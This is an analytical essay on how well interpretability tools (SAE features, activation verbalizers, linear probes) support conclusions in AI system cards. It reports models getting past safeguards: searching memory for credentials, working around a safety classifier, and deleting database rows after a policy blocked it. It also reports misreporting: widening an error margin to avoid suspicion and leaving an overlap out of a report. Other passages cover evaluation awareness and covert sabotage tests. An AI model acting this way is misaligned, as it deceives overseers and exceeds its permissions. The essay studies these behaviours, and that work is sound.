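In one transcript, the model lacked the credentials it needed and searched for them in the memory of a running program. The researchers reduced this searching by steering an SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" in either direction. When they turned the feature down, the model pursued the task by ordinary means. When they turned it up, the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering toward a similar feature increased the misbehavior and stronger steering reduced it.

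Anthropic proposes that such features represent both a forbidden action and disapproval of it. As support, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature are all negative and intense, including "disgusted" and "enraged". The refusals are stronger evidence than these similarities, which reach only 0.13. Vectors for related emotions also probably resemble one another, so the ten vectors amount to much less than ten separate pieces of evidence.

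A reader could correctly guess from the label that this feature would matter, but not that steering it in either direction would reduce the behavior. The experimental result may not hold for later versions, because the researchers found that the effects of individual features often changed as training continued. Stable sparsity and reconstruction error across snapshots therefore don't guarantee that a feature keeps its role.

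### Conclusions drawn from silence

Mythos Preview was once told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features fired while it wrote the search, so Anthropic took the leak to be an accident.

The model then submitted the leaked number and widened its stated margin of error so that the answer would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion activated, but the model's visible reasoning is enough to show that it was trying to avoid suspicion. By contrast, the claim that the search was an accident relies partly on the known features staying inactive. That is informative only if a deliberate search would have activated one of them, and the researchers didn't test that in this case. The model was working on an unrelated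 problem at the time, which is separate evidence that the search was an accident.

Anthropic drew a broader conclusion about Opus 4.6, observing no particularly concerning patterns in how its features changed during later training. Researchers identified the features whose activity had increased or decreased most between stages of that training and inspected them by hand. They found, for example, that features for skepticism about supernatural claims became more active on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. This kind of analysis can find real problems, since it had earlier revealed a sharp rise in evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

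Comparing stages of training in this way doesn't require a list of concepts, because researchers look for features that changed, whatever those features represent. But a feature that rose sharply and that nobody could interpret would have been hard to classify as concerning or harmless. Anthropic presents examples of the "more notable and interpretable" features but doesn't report what share of the features its researchers could interpret. If that share was small, the absence of concerning patterns shows little.

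### Descriptions written by another model

An activation oracle is a language model that reads another model's activations and describes them in words. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and trained their oracles to answer specific questions. The version in the Opus 4.6 card instead takes the activation for a single token and writes 256 tokens of free text about it. Anthropic fine-tuned this oracle from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6.

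In one example, the model had read the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Given the activation at the end of the line, the oracle wrote that the next line would probably be about a rabbit. It also suggested that the text came from the internet between about 2015 and 2020, though nothing in the line indicates a date.

By the time of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had renamed its oracles "activation verbalizers" and warned that they may make up details. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if the verbalizers' descriptions mention it consistently, especially across several tokens. This guards against random inventions, but it would not catch a verbalizer that consistently described an unfamiliar representation as the nearest familiar one.

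Verbalizers depend on language more than SAEs do. A latent that nobody can describe is still in the SAE's dictionary as a direction with a record of activity, and researchers can count it, remove it or monitor it. A verbalizer produces only words. If an activation represented something that words can't capture, the verbalizer would presumably still produce fluent text about it, and a reader would have no sign that anything was missing.

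Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a way to measure the loss. A second model, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from the description alone:

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{x}$$

The design resembles an SAE with a passage of text in place of the sparse code. A large difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ would show that the description left something out. A small difference would not prove that people fully understand the description, because the reconstructor might rely on details of the wording that people overlook.

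Verbalizers and SAE features can also suggest different interpretations of the same event. When a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a workaround. Features for secrecy and policy violations fired, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles these results by saying that the features track the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. A short label like "policy violation" doesn't show which of these a feature tracks.

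The descriptions matter most for detecting evaluation awareness that the model doesn't mention. In audits of Mythos Preview, they helped the researchers find some form of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, most of which never mentioned it. The researchers found it in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside Anthropic. But a linear probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact rates are uncertain.

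To find out whether this awareness improves behavior in tests, the researchers tried to reduce it in Opus 4.6. They recorded activations for paired prompts, such as one saying that the AI was being tested and one saying that it was having a conversation, and subtracted one set from the other. They then steered the model away from the resulting direction, which they had found without using SAE features.

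One of the four directions Anthropic tried made misaligned behavior moderately more common, mostly by making the model more willing to cooperate with misuse. The other three, and some irrelevant control directions, had much smaller effects. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 might be somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests in real use than in tests. But in a blackmail test, the oracle still detected frequent signs of evaluation awareness even after the model had almost stopped mentioning it, so the experiment couldn't show how the model would behave without that awareness.

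In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on natural language autoencoders to analyze the model's internals and reported no findings from SAE features in that analysis. A Claude-based investigator read descriptions of the model's activations, mostly from an early snapshot, in transcripts that other monitors had flagged. It looked for representations that were inconsistent with the model's stated reasoning or contained information the model had not stated.

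In one transcript, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The descriptions at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report left out the overlap. In another transcript, the model used a workaround to delete rows from a database after a policy had blocked the deletion. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as having approved this, but the transcript contained no such approval.

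These are useful leads, and anyone can check that the note is missing. But the descriptions are the only evidence about the imagined grader, and Anthropic doesn't report steering experiments to test them. The investigator also read only flagged transcripts, so the results can't show how often the model conceals something in transcripts that look normal.

### Harmful intent and the plain linear probe

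In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs improve on ordinary methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a task that developers care about. They trained classifiers on activations from a chat version of Gemma 2. The prompts included jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as one that quotes a harmful request and asks only for its word count.

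The researchers trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. A linear probe with access to the whole activation might learn superficial differences between the training sets. The researchers hoped that a classifier using only a few latents would have to rely on the important concepts and so do better on new jailbreaks.

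The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. The best single latent did worse, although it sometimes came close after the researchers had trained the SAE further on chat conversations.

The linear probe was bound to have an advantage on the training data. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, the activity of latent $i$ depends on $e_i\cdot x$, where $e_i$ is its encoder direction, so checking whether the latent is above some level is the same as checking whether $e_i\cdot x$ is above some other level. A classifier based on one latent is therefore a linear probe restricted to the dictionary's encoder directions, whereas an ordinary probe can use any direction, including those. The restriction could have helped only on new kinds of prompts.

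SAEs did help the researchers find and remove irrelevant differences between some prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. Removing them may have made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since an uncorrected probe could have learned the brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes simple methods that find such flaws about as well. It also reports that adding SAE-based classifiers to a set of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

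Smith and colleagues then made improving SAEs a lower research priority and turned to other topics, including comparing models and studying deliberately deceptive ones. They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures. In a discussion with Marks, Nanda said the probing result was only one of his reasons. Several other practical applications had failed, researchers had found problems such as absorption and low sensitivity, and the few successes seemed niche or limited to discovery.

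Marks doubted that the experiment tested SAEs at all. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of understandable latents might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. He thought a fairer test would have people read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. This test would depend much more on names, because people can't sensibly approve or reject a latent they don't understand.

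### Whose concept does a probe find?

A probe might seem to avoid the problem of naming, since nobody has to interpret its direction. Its training shows otherwise. Given activations $x_j$, the researchers choose the probe's direction $w$ and offset $b$ to minimize

$$\sum_j \ell\big(y_j,\; w\cdot x_j + b\big).$$

Here $y_j$ records whether people consider prompt $j$ harmful, and $\ell$ measures how far the probe's output is from $y_j$. The probe cannot be trained without these labels, whereas the SAE's loss does not use them.

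Using the probe doesn't require assuming that the model has the same concept, though. Its success on harmful intent shows that the information is present, but Smith and colleagues point out that the probe's direction may mix many concepts. The SAE may have failed to learn a feature for harmful intent, or the model may not have one.

One reader of their post imagined that the model uses a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", that correlates 0.98 with the human concept of harmful intent. An SAE that found it would match human judgments less well than a probe trained on them, even though the SAE had correctly identified the model's concept. The reader suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. People can observe a refusal without deciding whether the request was harmful, so this would be a better test of whether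 a latent captures the model's own concept.

The human concept may still be the right one for a monitor. Developers who want to block harmful requests care whether people would consider a request harmful. They need the model's own concept of harm only if they want to predict or change how the model reacts.

### How much understanding is enough?

The DeepMind results fit Nanda's view of interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. A linear probe takes little compute, so it can be worth running even if it misses some cases and provides little information about how the model works.

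Marks also thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He describes SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. On his account, people who hoped to list every feature have the most reason to be disappointed.

He has higher hopes for what interpretability could do that other methods can't. He attributes only about 35% of its expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate that reasoning. Suppose one model tells people what it believes is true, and another tells them what they already think. If people are right about every training example, the two models give identical answers, and a probe trained on those examples can't tell them apart, but someone who could recognize the relevant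 latents might be able to.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* gives a small example in which a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies relied partly on gender. The researchers found latents related to gender and removed them, without needing data in which gender and profession were unrelated. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought but still defended the principle. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into better data as into interpretability.

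A participant in the exchange on X argued for a bolder program on the grounds that unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without human labels, is powerful and the only way to learn something new. Probes can't do this because someone must choose the concepts they detect.

The failures so far don't refute this argument, and Smith and colleagues admit that it is extremely hard to tell SAEs' fundamental problems from fixable ones. But they doubt that models have a definite set of "true concepts" that a better method could find. The bold program would still need people to understand whatever it found.

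### Which published conclusions would fall?

Suppose it turned out that most features in these models have no adequate description. The investigators rarely relied on most features in the first place, so the effect on their conclusions would be uneven:

| Anthropic's conclusion | Main support | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 did not misreport the tool's answer in order to deceive | A few readable features in an attribution graph | Mostly stands, but an unlabelled second cause becomes harder to exclude |
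| Changes in Opus 4.6's features during training showed no particularly concerning pattern | Inspection of the features that changed most | Loses much of its support |
| Mythos Preview saw the forbidden answer by accident | Silence of concerning features, and the context | Weaker, and more dependent on the context |
| Mythos Preview often represents a transgressive action as unsafe while taking it | Labelled features that fired, and verbalizer descriptions | Stands if those particular labels are right |
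| The risk from misalignment in Opus 5 is very low | Behavioral tests, limited ability to act covertly, and comparison with an earlier model | Stands |

None of the overall risk assessments in these cards depends on named features. Anthropic bases its judgment of Opus 5 mainly on the earlier model Claude Fable 5, which it had also rated very low risk, and on finding no new concerning properties. In one covert sabotage test, Opus 5 completed the harmful task unnoticed in only about 4–5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning. Neither argument uses a dictionary of features.

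However, a model could behave well only because it recognizes a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 5 before release, found the model could tell the institute's tests from real use when asked to. The institute also warned that models might act on a suspicion that they are being tested without mentioning it. It could not be confident that good behavior in its tests would carry over to real use. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had earlier declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because the model so often said it might be in a test.

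Evidence from inside the model is supposed to help check an audit's behavioral results. If most features were unnameable, that check would be weaker, and those results would deserve less confidence than they now get. Verbalizers could not simply replace the features, because they too have to describe every activation in words.
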